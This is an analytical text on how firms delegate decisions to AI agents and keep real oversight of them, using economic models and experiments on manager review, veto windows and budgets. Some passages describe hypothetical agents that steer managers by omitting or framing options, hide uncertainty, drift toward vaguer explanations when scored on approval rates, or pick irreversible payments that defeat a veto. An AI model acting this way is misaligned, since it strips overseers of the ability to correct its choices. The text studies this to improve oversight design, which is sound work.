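Overload is one of several things that can shift real authority to a subordinate even if the superior keeps the formal right to decide. A superior with many subordinates has less attention for each, so she approves more proposals without checking them. Aghion and Tirole find that a firm should give its superiors more subordinates than they can comfortably supervise. At the most profitable team size, an extra subordinate would reduce profits if everyone's behaviour stayed the same, but the other subordinates investigate more because a busier superior interferes less. A promise not to interfere would be less convincing, since a superior with spare time would gain by breaking it.

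Urgency has a similar effect. Suppose the superior can start investigating only after the subordinate has made a proposal, and a product earns nothing until she approves a version. The product would then earn B an hour if she found the best version and 0.9B an hour if she approved his. Each hour of study loses her 0.9B in earnings. If that hour gives her a 10% chance of finding the best version, which would earn an extra 0.1B an hour for the rest of the product's life, studying is worthwhile only if the product will last more than 90 hours. More generally, she should approve at once if α/(1 − α) ≥ h(1 − exp(−rT))/r, where h is the rate at which she initially learns, T is the product's life and r is her discount rate.

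A subordinate who knows his superior would prefer something else might therefore gain by proposing late, although the delay could make his superior suspicious. Software can create the same time pressure by accident. If the invoice agent sends its list 15 minutes before the bank's cut-off, the manager has good reason to approve it with little scrutiny.

A superior may also build a reputation for overruling people only when it matters. She might know that another project would earn slightly more and still let the subordinate's go ahead, so that he and his successors will keep investigating. Unlike a manager who rubber-stamps, she knows what she is giving up. This works only if she will deal with enough subordinates to make the reputation worth building. If she had only one decision to make, she would overrule him whenever she knew better. Aghion and Tirole also consider letting the subordinate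 act first and reversing the decision only if the loss justifies the cost.

Rewarding a subordinate for profits increases his real authority too, because he has more reason to find good projects and his manager has less reason to check them. Aghion and Tirole use this to explain how General Electric managed its businesses in the 1980s. Its corporate office ran the mature businesses through strict budgets and bonuses, but was closely involved in aerospace, aircraft engines and medical equipment, where good performance was harder to measure.

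Improving an AI agent can have the same effect on its manager. The value of a little more attention is proportional to 1 − αe, which is 0.145 in the example above but about 0.02 if α and e both rise to 0.99. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes related research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that as AI systems become more reliable, organisations may find it harder and more expensive to motivate people to oversee them.

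Adding more approvers does not always restore real authority. If several partners share the profits equally, each has less reason to investigate, because the others get most of the benefit. In Aghion and Tirole's model, this can leave the group less likely to know the payoffs than a single owner would be. But if each partner can do a little checking with very little effort and finds anything beyond that prohibitively difficult, a larger group will know more. Three signatures on an invoice might therefore mean that each person checked a different document, or that each relied on the others.

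### Why a subordinate may withhold information

A subordinate often knows something at the outset that would make his superior's investigation easier, such as which projects deserve a look. Telling her makes her more likely to learn the payoffs. When she has the right to overrule him, he gets βb for certain if she learns the payoffs and can expect eb if she doesn't, where e is the chance that he knows them himself. He therefore gains from telling her only if β is greater than e. If e is 0.95, for example, he keeps quiet at β = 0.8 and speaks up at β = 0.97.

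A subordinate who has the right to decide doesn't need to withhold information to avoid being overruled. He picks the option he prefers when he knows the payoffs, and when he doesn't, he benefits from his manager's knowledge. So a company that keeps the right to overrule him may lose information. For example, a warehouse supervisor who wants to stay on good terms with suppliers might tell the finance director less about which deliveries look doubtful if the director can overturn his payments.

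Aghion and Tirole find that the result can reverse when objectives are closely aligned and sharing information takes some effort. A well-informed subordinate who makes his own decisions hardly needs his superior's help, so he may not bother to tell her anything. If she can overrule him, he may share what he knows because he wants her to choose well.

### Which parts of the model fit an AI agent

The information gap carries over. An agent that has read every document in a dispute may know far more about it than a manager who has two minutes to approve the settlement. Congruence carries over too, although it has different causes. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) argues that most present-day agents have no hidden agenda, meaning goals they would pursue against their users' instructions, but that imperfect alignment can still produce undesirable behaviour. α falls below 1 if the agent sometimes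 chooses something other than the company's best option, perhaps because its instructions put too much weight on speed.

Congruence also varies by type of case. The invoice agent and the company may almost always agree about packaging but often disagree about a supplier with whom settling slowly is worthwhile. If α is 0.5 in those disputes, the right to overrule the agent is worth $95 per dispute instead of $19. An average α across all 10,000 invoices would hide the cases in which the manager's right is most valuable.

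The argument about initiative applies less easily to AI agents. An agent doesn't lose motivation when a manager overrules it, and its chance of knowing the payoffs depends on the model, the records it can read and how much computing the company pays for. The company can improve all of these without giving the agent any decision rights. It therefore has no reason to overload a manager on purpose, to let an inferior settlement through to keep the agent motivated, or to make the job attractive to the agent. The saving in the manager's time alone has to justify the loss of control. The people who work with the agent may still put in more or less effort depending on who decides.

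The model also assumes that a subordinate who knows nothing will admit it, because a random proposal could hurt him as well. But an AI agent that has misread a contract may propose a settlement as confidently as one that has read it correctly. Suppose that in the 5% of disputes where the agent lacks the facts, it proposes a settlement that loses the company $2,000. A manager with a 10% chance of knowing the payoffs would replace a tenth of these settlements with the right one, leaving the company $4,000 better off each time. This adds $20 per dispute to the $19 above. About half the value of the right to overrule would then come from catching mistakes, unless the agent could recognise that it lacked the facts and escalate.

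A subordinate's reason to withhold information is a private benefit, which an AI agent doesn't obviously have. But a company could create a similar incentive by scoring the agent on how often managers approve its proposals. An explanation that helped the manager find a better settlement would then lower the agent's score, and training the agent on that score could favour vaguer explanations. It would take testing to find out whether real agents learn this, but the possibility is a good reason not to make the approval rate a target.

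### Deciding what the manager can choose from

More time and expertise would help a manager who rubber-stamps, but they are less useful if she already understands every option in front of her and doesn't know which ones the agent left out. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the person without formal authority chooses which payoffs to disclose, although the superior can investigate all the projects herself. If a manager works only from the agent's list, the agent has real authority even when she studies the list carefully.

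Suppose a supplier bills the company $5,000 for 100 crates but delivers only 60. The company could pay in full and claim a credit later, refuse the invoice, or pay $3,000 for the crates that arrived. Refusing could interrupt next week's delivery. Paying $3,000 is best, but it keeps the case open until the other crates arrive. The agent has instructions to minimise the average time to settle, so it offers the manager only full payment or refusal. She reads the documents, compares the two options and sensibly approves full payment. The log records an informed human decision, but the company has paid $2,000 for crates it may never receive.

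The agent could also have steered her without leaving anything out. It might have listed full payment first and labelled it "standard settlement", then put part payment at the bottom with a warning that the case would remain open. Both descriptions would be true, but a busy manager would probably choose full payment.

A company can limit this by having a person write a standard list of settlements whose cost the agent must always estimate, and by letting the manager add another. It can also have managers write down what they would do in a few disputes before they see the agent's options. Both methods take time, so they make more sense for a $5,000 dispute than for a $40 one. Whoever writes the standard list also gains some authority, which is a reason not to assign it to a department with an interest in the outcome.

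Short lists are not harmful in themselves. The vending-machine workers who could reduce at most two products per machine did better than those with unlimited discretion. The retailer set that limit, and the workers chose which products to change.

### Does calling an AI an employee change how people check it?

In the model, a superior decides how much to investigate by comparing costs and benefits. A real manager's attention may also depend on whether she thinks of the AI as a tool she uses or a colleague she has given a job. Emma Wiles of Boston University and colleagues from Boston Consulting Group (BCG) tested this in an experiment that Krass describes in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*. They recruited 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources or finance in the United States, Canada and the European Union. Of these, 31% said they already framed AI as a teammate or employee,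 and 23% said their company listed AI agents on its organisational or work charts.

Each participant had 20 minutes to review up to five documents, such as job descriptions or budgets, in which the researchers had planted errors. The experiment randomly assigned each participant to be told that the documents came from an AI tool, an AI employee called ALEX-3, or a human employee called Alex. The trial's registration, Bedard (2026), *AI Framing and Review Behavior*, specified that everyone in the same field would see the same documents and errors, in an order that varied between participants. The final analysis covered 813 managers.

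Across the full sample, labelling the work as coming from an AI employee rather than an AI tool made no statistically significant difference to how many errors managers caught. The label did appear to matter to managers whose organisations already had AI agents on their org charts. According to HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, these managers caught about 16% fewer errors when they thought the work came from an AI employee. Heil (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, gives 17% from a newer version of the paper. The share asking for further review rose by 22 percentage points from a base of 50%. These managers also assigned about 9 percentage points less of the accountability to themselves and about 8 points more to the AI.

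According to HCAMag, Wiles explains that people blame themselves for a mistake in a spreadsheet, but might blame the spreadsheet if they called it Steve. One manager told the researchers that when an agent named Kevin gets something wrong, people ask why Kevin made the mistake. This fits Aghion and Tirole's model if B is what the manager personally has at stake. A manager who expects Kevin to be blamed has less to lose from a bad approval, and so less reason to investigate. Asking for another review reduces her share of the blame further. But this behavior isn't a general effect of delegation. Heil notes that managers who thought a human had done the work checked more of it themselves and asked for fewer extra reviews.

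The null result in the full sample doesn't rule out the subgroup effect. If 23% of managers caught 16% fewer errors and the label had no effect on anyone else, the full sample would catch less than 4% fewer, which an experiment of this size could easily miss. But the subgroup is small. If it makes up 23% of the 813 managers in the analysis, it contains about 187 people, or roughly 62 per label. If each gave one yes-or-no answer about further review, the 95% confidence interval around the 22-point increase would run from about 5 to 39 points.

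It is also unclear how the researchers arrived at this subgroup. They registered a plan to balance the three groups by field, how often participants reviewed other people's work and how often they used AI. The public part of the registration does not mention organisational charts, and Heil says that this was not the main subgroup comparison the researchers had registered. Researchers who can divide a sample in many ways have a good chance of finding an effect somewhere. The drop in errors caught, the extra requests for review and the shift in accountability are consistent with one another, but they come from the same few people, so they are not independent confirmation.

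Even if the effect is real, the charts may not have caused it. The researchers randomly assigned the labels, but not which companies put AI agents on their charts. Those companies may have more experience with AI, or managers who trust it more. *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), a summary of the research by BCG, the co-authors' firm, reports that managers caught 18% fewer errors when the AI was framed as an employee, but it doesn't mention that the effect appeared only in a subgroup.

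The extra reviews might make up for the weaker checking, but the researchers did not observe what later reviewers found. Managers' requests also depended heavily on price. Krass reports that 98% of the control group asked for another review when it was free, against 45% when they were told it would be costly. At the invoice company, 22 more requests per 100 approvals would cost $440 at $20 each. The reviews would pay for themselves if they caught one wrong payment in about every 450 approvals, but they would catch nothing if the second reviewer assumed the first had read the documents.

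Kropp, Bedard and colleagues found that calling the AI an employee did not meaningfully increase people's intention to adopt the technology, so the label had no obvious benefit to offset these risks. They advise companies to give each agent an accountable human owner, set minimum standards for reviewing high-stakes decisions, and make clear who remains responsible when someone passes work on. A reporting line alone may not achieve this, since the experiment already presented ALEX-3 as an employee whom the participant supervised.

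## How an AI's authority changes the effort people make

A warehouse supervisor who expects an AI agent to settle a disputed invoice has less reason to count the crates in the loading bay. If the agent then fails to find a good settlement, nobody else will have the answer. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts Aghion and Tirole's model to this problem. A principal, here the company, gives the final decision to either a human or an AI, and the human then chooses how hard to investigate.

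### The model

With probability E, the AI learns what every option is worth, without any effort, and then picks the company's favourite. The supervisor learns the same things with probability e, but the effort reduces his payoff by e²/2. Payoffs otherwise follow Aghion and Tirole's model, with B and b set to 1 for simplicity, so the company gets α from the supervisor's favourite settlement and he gets β from the company's.

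If the AI has the final say, its choice goes ahead whenever it knows the payoffs, which happens in a fraction E of disputes. The supervisor's work matters only in the remaining 1 − E, so he chooses effort e = 1 − E. The company's expected payoff is E + (1 − E)²α.

If the supervisor has the final say, he makes his own choice when he knows the payoffs and otherwise accepts the AI's recommendation if it has one. That fallback is worth βE to him, so he chooses effort e = 1 − βE, and the company's expected payoff is (1 − βE)α + βE². Because β is at most 1, he works at least as hard with the final say as without it. Under both arrangements, he works less as the AI improves.

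### When a better AI leaves the company worse off

Suppose α is 0.8, the AI has the final say, and the best settlement of a dispute saves the company $2,000.

| Chance that the AI knows the payoffs (E) | Chance that the supervisor does (e) | Company's payoff | Saving per dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI) | 1 | 0.80 | $1,600 |
| 0.375 | 0.625 | 0.6875 | $1,375 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.70 | $1,400 |
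| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.80 | $1,600 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.908 | $1,816 |

The company loses money on this AI until E reaches 0.75. The loss is largest when the AI finds the best settlement in 37.5% of disputes. By then, the supervisor has cut back so much that in 23% of disputes neither of them knows what to do. The company breaks even when E reaches 2 − 1/α, a threshold that is higher when the supervisor's goals are closer to the company's. If α were 1, only a perfect AI would match the supervisor working alone. If α were 0.5 or less, any improvement in the AI would help.

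The size of the loss depends heavily on the assumed cost of effort. When effort costs e²/2, a supervisor without an AI investigates until he is certain to find the answer, which few real supervisors could do. If investigating cost him twice as much, he would find the answer half the time on his own. The company's payoff would then be 0.40 without the AI and 0.53 with an AI at E = 0.375, and it would rise with every further improvement in the AI. With quadratic costs, a better AI can lower the payoff only if the unaided supervisor would find the answer more than 1/(2α) of the time, or 62.5% when α is 0.8. The calculation also leaves out the value of the supervisor's saved time, which the company could use elsewhere.

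### Who should have the final say

Now suppose α is 0.9 and E is 0.5. If the AI has the final say, the supervisor's chance of knowing the payoffs is 0.5 and the company gets 0.725. If the supervisor has the final say, the result depends on β, which measures how much he likes what the AI would choose.

With β at 0.2, the manager dislikes the AI's choices and works hard to avoid accepting them. His chance of knowing the payoffs rises to 0.9, and the company gets 0.86. With β at 0.9, he is nearly as happy with the AI's choice as with his own, so his chance rises only to 0.55. The company then gets 0.72, slightly less than if it had let the AI decide. The company does equally well under either arrangement when β is 0.875. In this model, a manager who agrees with the AI has the least reason to check it, so giving him authority is less safe than a company might expect.

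In general, AI authority beats human authority by E[1 − 2α + αβ + (α − β)E] under these assumptions. Athey and colleagues' working paper gives a simpler condition, that the AI should decide if 1 ≥ αβ. This is always true, since neither α nor β can exceed 1, so the AI would decide even in the β = 0.2 case, where the company would lose 0.135 as a result. The error comes from inverting the ratio of the two effort levels.

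The working paper also gives (1 − α)(1 − 2E)B as the benefit of AI authority over human authority. When β is 1, this expression is actually the difference between the two arrangements in how much the company gains from a small improvement in the AI. The difference in payoffs is E(1 − E)(1 − α)B, which is never negative. At α = 0.9 and E = 0.75, the paper's expression equals −0.05, which appears to favour the human, but the company would do better by 0.019 with the AI in charge. The model's main point, that authority affects effort, still holds after both corrections.

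In this second case the company would do best without the AI, earning 0.90 from the supervisor alone. This again reflects the assumption that he would always find the answer. If effort cost him twice as much, the company would earn 0.45 without the AI, 0.61 with the AI in charge, and 0.68 with the supervisor in charge if β were 0.2.

### Four kinds of AI

Athey and colleagues sort AI systems by who has the final say and whether the company wants the AI to be as good as possible.

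| Kind | Final say | AI the company wants | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | AI | The best available | The AI is close to perfect, so human effort hardly matters |
| Unreliable | AI | Less reliable than it could be | The human's goals differ from the company's, but the company still needs the human's effort when the AI has no answer |
| Augmentation | Human | The best available | The AI is fairly weak, goals are close, and effort falls little as the AI improves |
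| Antagonistic | Human | Biased towards choices the human dislikes | The AI is fairly weak, goals are close, and effort falls sharply as the AI improves |

An invoice agent that pays matched invoices unsupervised is a replacement AI. One that ranks disputed invoices for the supervisor to settle is an augmentation AI.

The case for an unreliable AI is weaker than the table suggests. In the first example, the company's payoff falls and then rises as E increases, so the worst choice is an intermediate value. A company whose best available AI had E = 0.5 could raise its payoff from 0.70 to 0.712 by degrading the AI to E = 0.2, but it would get 0.80 by switching the AI off. Deliberately choosing an intermediate level makes sense only if human effort drops sharply once the AI passes some point, and the company would then want an AI just short of that point. Miller (2020), in an article for Stanford's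 business school based on an interview with Athey, describes this as a sweet spot where the AI errs often enough to keep people alert. To find it, the company would have to know how its staff's effort responds to each level of reliability, and the right level would differ between supervisors.

An antagonistic AI motivates the human by threatening him with a bad outcome. Suppose the company alters the AI used by the supervisor with β at 0.9, so that half its recommendations are worth 0.8 to the company and nothing to him. His chance of knowing the payoffs rises from 0.55 to 0.775. The company's payoff rises from 0.72 to 0.80, which is still below the 0.90 it would get without the AI. If effort costs twice as much, the company does better with the AI than without it, but making the AI antagonistic raises the company's payoff only from 0.61 to 0.62. The model also leaves out how the supervisor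 might react once he works out why the AI keeps recommending settlements he dislikes.

In Miller's article, Athey gives the example of hiring managers who prefer applicants who resemble them. An AI trained on their past decisions would learn the same preference and keep them happy. An unbiased AI would antagonise these managers because it is better at what the company wants. They might then read every application more carefully, but only to argue for their favourites, which defends the bias the company was trying to remove. If the company lets the AI overrule them, decisions will be less biased, but the managers will be less motivated.

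### Recruiters with better and worse AI

The best-known evidence that good AI makes people careless predates today's AI agents. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 applications each for a software engineering job. Their only task was to pick out applicants with strong mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey of adult skills, so he knew how each applicant had scored on a maths test. The recruiters earned their usual hourly rate plus up to $20 for accuracy.

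Dell'Acqua randomly gave recruiters no AI, an AI that was right about 75% of the time, one that was right about 85% of the time, or one that reported the correct answer. He told them how accurate their AI was and let them practise with feedback on the first 12 applications. The main analysis covers the other 32 applications and excludes 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

| AI | Recruiters' accuracy | Seconds per application |
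|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 20.2 |
| About 75% accurate | 75.4% | 30.2 |
| About 85% accurate | 74.4% | 18.8 |
| Perfect | 84.8% | 18.8 |

Recruiters with the 75% AI spent much longer on each application than those with the 85% AI, but the one-point difference in their accuracy could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). On a ten-point scale that also accounted for recruiters' confidence, those with the weaker AI scored higher, and the difference was close to the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.05 and 0.06). Dell'Acqua's other measure of effort, the number of times recruiters clicked to reveal more of an application, did not differ significantly.

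The time recruiters spent doesn't fit the idea of falling asleep very well. Those with the 85% AI spent about as long as those with no AI, so there is little sign that good AI made them put in less effort than they would have alone. The weaker AI slowed people down, perhaps because they knew that one recommendation in four was wrong and spent extra time deciding whether to believe each one. In Athey and colleagues' model, by contrast, effort is highest with no AI and falls steadily as the AI improves.

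Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the 85%-accurate AI would have done far better without the recruiters, who lowered its accuracy to 74%. On this reading, they overruled it too often. Results from the group with perfect AI support this view. Recruiters in that group were told the AI was right more than 99% of the time, yet they still overruled it often enough to get about 15% of the applications wrong.

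Collins also notes that the instructions for the two AIs differed in more than the accuracy figure. They said the better AI performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the weaker one performed "well" and made "some". This wording might have changed how carefully people worked. Collins expects the accuracy result not to replicate but is more optimistic about the time result. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that people adjust their effort to what they hear about an AI, but it gives companies little reason to choose a worse one. Dell'Acqua suggests that stronger incentives might keep people attentive.

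### What people do with authority

Athey and colleagues assume that people respond to authority only through their payoffs. In *The Lure of Authority*, Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013) tested this assumption in laboratory games based on Aghion and Tirole's model. They recruited 504 people, mostly students in Zurich, and the games did not involve AI.

In the main game, a principal and an agent (both human) faced 35 face-down cards. One card paid the principal 40 points, another paid the agent 40, and the rest paid nothing. Each player also earned 20 or 35 points from the other's 40-point card, depending on the version. They could always take a safe option worth 10 points. The principal first decided whether to keep the right to choose the card or give it to the agent. Both then chose an effort level from 0 to 100, which was their percentage chance of seeing all the cards. The player without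 the right could recommend a card, but the other player made the choice. Players completed ten rounds with changing partners.

In two versions, the principal earned 35 points from the agent's favourite card, so she lost little by letting him choose and gained from his extra effort. A principal who cared only about her expected earnings should always have delegated, but principals did so in only 35.5% of rounds in one version and 42.7% in the other. Those who delegated earned 30.4% and 44.5% more, respectively, than those who didn't. Misjudging the agents does not explain most of this reluctance. Even on the principals' own estimates of how hard the agents would work, delegating would have raised their expected earnings in 68% and 92% of the cases in which they kept control. Practice helped somewhat, but other participants who played 50 rounds with a larger reward for delegating still delegated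 in only 56.5% of the last 25.

People seem reluctant to delegate partly because they dislike being overruled. A principal who had delegated, seen the cards and then watched the agent pick his own favourite was less likely to delegate in the next round than one who had earned the same amount without seeing the cards. In another test, principals who could not see the cards after delegating, and so could not be overruled, delegated in 67.1% of rounds. In a comparable game where they could be overruled, they delegated in only 41.3%, although delegating paid more there. Fehr and colleagues think the principals wanted to avoid the regret of seeing the best card, being unable to choose it and knowing exactly what they had lost by giving up control.

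Authority also changed effort by more than the payoffs justified. When the principal's and agent's interests were furthest apart, principals who kept control chose an average effort of 66, although their best response to what they expected of the agent was about 55, and 49% of their agents chose zero effort. Across all versions of the experiment, subordinates chose zero effort between 28.5% and 54% of the time, even though raising it from 0 to 5 cost only 0.06 points. Other subordinates tried harder than their payoffs justified, so subordinates' average effort was mostly close to the prediction. A company with a single warehouse supervisor can't count on that average, because its supervisor may be one of those who make no effort.

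These results give a company some reason to leave the final say with a person when it badly needs that person's effort. They also give it reason to be cautious when managers insist on keeping a decision right, since the managers may value control for its own sake. It is less clear how far either result applies to AI. People might mind being overruled by software more than being overruled by a colleague, or they might mind it less because no colleague has won the argument.

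### Other ways to keep people checking

The argument for a worse AI also depends on the order in which people and AI work. In Athey and colleagues' model, the supervisor must decide how hard to investigate before he learns whether the AI has found an answer. If the AI instead goes first and escalates the disputes it cannot settle, the supervisor knows that his work will affect the outcome, so he puts full effort into each of these disputes. The company then gets E + (1 − E)α. With α at 0.8 and E at 0.375, this is 0.875, compared with 0.6875 when the supervisor and the AI work at the same time. Any improvement in the AI now helps the company. However, the escalated disputes take longer to settle, and the arrangement depends on the AI recognising when it lacks the answer.

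A company can also pay people to think for themselves. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025) show in *When Thinking Pays Off* why a sensible employee may follow an AI that she knows is less accurate than she is. She will accept its answer unless she is more accurate by at least the cost of her effort divided by what she personally has at stake. If working out the answer costs a clerk $2 in effort, and being right is worth $20 more to her than being wrong, she will follow an AI that is up to 10 percentage points less accurate than she is. If she is right 80% of the time, a bonus of $2.50 for each correct answer she works out herself would remove her reason to follow a less accurate AI.

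One experiment tested bonuses for working out an answer instead of accepting the AI's. Its 180 participants had five minutes to identify up to 30 distorted images. For each image, they saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then chose whether to accept that answer or work out their own. The first group earned 6p for every correct answer. The second earned 3p for every correct answer, plus 3p if they had worked it out themselves. The third also earned 3p, plus 6p for working it out when the AI's confidence was low.

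| Payment | Accepted the AI's answer | Accuracy | Accuracy where people usually beat the AI | Images completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 50.5% | 64.3% | 49.9% | 25.4 |
| Bonus on every image | 13.0% | 63.2% | 48.2% | 26.9 |
| Bonus when the AI had low confidence | 19.9% | 65.3% | 57.3% | 23.6 |

Both bonuses made people rely on the AI much less, an effect too large to be chance. The evidence on accuracy is weaker. Holstein and colleagues report all these differences as statistically significant, but the overall changes in accuracy are only about a tenth of a standard deviation, too small to distinguish from zero in an ordinary comparison of two groups of 60 people. The targeted bonus also slowed people down. Multiplying accuracy by the number of images gives roughly 15.4 correct answers per person with that bonus, compared with 16.3 with no bonus.

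Paying for independent work on every image encouraged people to pretend to do it. In 45% of cases, participants in that group chose to work out an answer and then submitted the same one as the AI, compared with 17% in the group without a bonus. Some had no doubt reached the same answer honestly, but others wrote that they had agreed with the AI all along and wanted the money. An invoice clerk paid a bonus for checking delivery notes could similarly collect it by opening each note without reading it.

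A company could pay for errors caught instead, but this bonus becomes a weaker incentive to check as the AI improves. If the invoice agent makes one mistake in 1,000 payments, a clerk who earns $50 for each mistake she finds can expect to earn 5 cents per invoice checked. If the company planted one false invoice in every 50 and blocked its payment, she could expect about $1.05 per invoice, and still about $1 however good the agent became. More generally, *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) warns that neither better AI nor stronger incentives will improve everyone's work, because either can prompt some workers to change how they work, such as by delegating a task they used to do themselves.

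### When the AI hardly needs help

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, measured how people respond to an AI's confidence and used the results to look for the best way to divide work between people and the AI. Participants classified statements as true or false and earned more for accuracy. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave a probability that each statement was true. The researchers first estimated how often people were right at each level of AI confidence. They then tested five ways of dividing the work, and their predictions of accuracy were within 1.6 percentage points of the results for all five.

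In this experiment, people put in less effort when the AI was confident, as Athey and colleagues would expect, but the loss was too small to justify hiding the AI's confidence from them. For example, if the AI is 60% sure of one statement and 100% sure of another, the company could report both as 80%. People might then work harder on the second statement, but they were more accurate on average when they saw the true figures.

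The bigger problem was that people gave the AI too little weight. When it was confident, they would have been right more often by following it. Agarwal and colleagues trace this almost entirely to people's overconfidence in their own information. The best design therefore let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and gave people the uncertain ones, along with its estimate. This beat leaving every case to the AI. The benefit came from how the cases were divided, since showing people the AI's estimate on the uncertain ones added almost nothing.

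In the August 2026 version of the paper, the researchers also estimate what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. The best design would still send a substantial, though much smaller, share of statements to people, but it would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. A company would therefore gain little from degrading the AI to make its fact-checkers work harder. The researchers combined the new model's estimates with their earlier findings on how people respond, rather than running the experiment again. This assumes that people would treat a given level of confidence from the new model as they had from the old one.

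Fact-checking also suits AI better than some invoice disputes do. The participants had no special knowledge of the statements, but a warehouse supervisor may have seen damaged crates that nobody has recorded.

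## Prior approval, later veto and fixed limits

A company can split a decision between the agent and the manager. It can let the agent choose and the manager block the choice, let the agent choose freely up to a limit, or have the agent collect the evidence and a person decide based on it.

| Arrangement | What goes in | What the agent may do | What the manager does | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
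| Prior approval | A proposal and its evidence | Carry out what the manager approves | Agrees or refuses before anything happens | Proposals queue, or the manager rubber-stamps them |
| Later veto | A record of what the agent has done | Act at once | Stops or reverses the action within a set time | Nobody notices the mistake in time |
| Budget or rule | A limit written in advance | Anything inside the limit | Sets the limit and revises it | The limit blocks good actions and lets through bad ones that fit inside it |
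| Agent gathers evidence | Questions to ask or records to search | Interview, search and summarise | Judges the case | The evidence leaves out something that matters |
| Agent may grant, only a person may refuse | A request | Grant it or pass it on | Decides the requests passed on | Nobody looks at requests granted by mistake |

Prior approval and a later veto differ most when the manager does nothing. If the accounts manager is ill for a day, no proposed payments go out under prior approval, while all of them go out under a later veto. A day's delay is harmless for most supplier invoices, but an agent that freezes a company card after a suspicious purchase would be of little use if it had to wait for the manager to return.

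### The cost of reversing a decision

Aghion and Tirole call the later veto "contingent delegation". The subordinate starts a project without approval, and the superior may later evaluate it and stop it at a cost c to herself. In their example, the superior's favourite project earns her B, and the subordinate's earns her nothing when they disagree. B has two possible values, one below c and one above it, so she overrules him only when B is above c, even if she knows that her own project would have earned her more in both cases.

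Suppose the best settlement of an invoice dispute saves the company $500 half the time and $3,500 the other half, still $2,000 on average. Reopening a settlement costs $800 in staff time and goodwill. When the manager knows the agent has chosen a worthless settlement, stopping it beforehand gains the company $2,000 on average. Reversing it afterwards gains $2,700 in the $3,500 disputes and isn't worth doing in the $500 ones, so the average gain is $1,350. With the probabilities used earlier, the value of the right to overrule the agent falls from $19 to about $13 per dispute.

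The company gets more initiative from a human subordinate in return, because the reversal cost lets him trust that his superior won't overrule him over small sums, even if she has no reputation to protect. Aghion and Tirole see the same arrangement in politics, where a legislature can take power back from a president only through impeachment, and in companies, where managers may lose control after a takeover.

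Making decisions hard to reverse has no such benefit with an AI agent. The company should make them as easy to reverse as it can, and use a later veto only if it saves time or reviews. It should also prevent the agent from making reversal harder. For example, an agent that can choose between an ordinary bank transfer and an instant one that the bank cannot recall can in effect choose whether the manager can overrule it.

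### When a veto window beats prior approval

Suppose 1,000 of the monthly invoices come from suppliers the company has used for less than a year, and the agent would pay 30 of them wrongly, losing $60,000 a month. Under prior approval, the manager reviews all 1,000 invoices, which costs $20,000 and prevents the whole loss if she never misses an error.

Now suppose the agent pays immediately. The company can recall a payment within one day for $50 in fees and staff time, but after that it can't recover the money. By the evening, the warehouse has posted its delivery count and some suppliers have queried their payment notices. This information casts doubt on 100 payments, which the manager reviews at a cost of $2,000. If those 100 include 27 of the 30 wrong payments, the recalls cost $1,350 and the three missed errors cost $6,000. The total is $9,350, less than half the cost of prior approval.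 If they include only 15 of the wrong payments, the total is $32,750 and prior approval costs less.

To find the break-even point, let r be the cost of a review, d the cost of delaying an invoice for approval, and p the share of payments that are wrong. Let s be the share of payments the manager reviews during the window, f the share of errors she catches in time, c the cost of a recall and L the loss from an error she misses. Prior approval costs r + d per invoice, and a later veto costs sr + p[fc + (1 − f)L]. The veto is cheaper when

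(1 − s)r + d > p[fc + (1 − f)L].

The left side is the saving from fewer reviews and less delay, and the right side is the cost of recalls and missed errors. With the numbers above, if delay costs nothing, f must be above about 72%, which means catching at least 22 of the 30 errors. If delay costs $10 per invoice, 55% is enough.

This assumes that a manager who approves payments beforehand catches every error. If she catches only 90%, the last term becomes (0.9 − f)L and the break-even point falls from 72% to 62%. A company that uses a realistic catch rate for vetoes but assumes prior approval catches every error will therefore keep prior approval for too many payments.

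Holding the payments until evening might work better still. The agent would decide in the morning and notify the suppliers, and the money would leave at six o'clock unless the manager stopped it. She would have the same information, and there would be no recalls to pay for. If she catches 27 errors a month, this saves $1,350, so holding the payments is worthwhile if it costs less than $1.35 per invoice. For an invoice due in 30 days, it costs almost nothing. Paying first makes more sense when a supplier won't release an urgent part without the money.

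### Noticing a mistake in time

*Intelligent AI Delegation* lists reversibility among the properties of a task that should determine how tightly to control it. Executing a financial trade, deleting a database or sending an external email calls for stricter limits than drafting an email or flagging a database entry. Reversibility is a sensible way to start sorting tasks, but whether a company can undo an action also depends on when it discovers the mistake. It can recover a deleted database only until someone overwrites the backup. If the bank will recall a payment only within a day, a company that checks its payments once a week cannot, in practice, rely on reversing one.

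Suppose errors surface at a constant rate, after an average of τ days. The share that the company notices within a window of w days is then 1 − exp(−w/τ). With a one-day window, the company catches 86% of errors if they take half a day to surface on average, but only 28% if they take three days. A one-day window reaches the 72% break-even point only if the average is about 19 hours or less. If the average is three days, the window must last nearly four days to reach that point.

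The veto window also has to include hours when somebody is checking. If the agent pays an invoice at 5 p.m. on Friday and the accounts office is closed at weekends, a 24-hour window gives the manager no chance to veto the payment. A company can fix this by counting the window in working hours or by having the agent hold doubtful payments until Monday.

Slow detection is more dangerous with an agent because it can repeat a mistake quickly. If it misreads the currency on one supplier's invoices, it may pay 40 of them before anyone queries the first. Each payment might have been easy to recall on the day it was made, but by then it is too late to recall most of them. The company could cap the total value of the agent's unreconciled payments, so that the agent must stop when many errors could have gone unnoticed.

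### Budgets and rules

Such a cap is a budget, which Jensen and Meckling treat as a way to assign decision rights. A budget in money gives its holder more discretion than an allocation of particular equipment or space, because the holder can substitute one thing for another. An agent with $50,000 a month for freight can switch from road to rail when rail is cheaper. If the company gives it $30,000 for road and $20,000 for rail and forbids transfers, the agent can't use information about this week's prices to shift spending between them.

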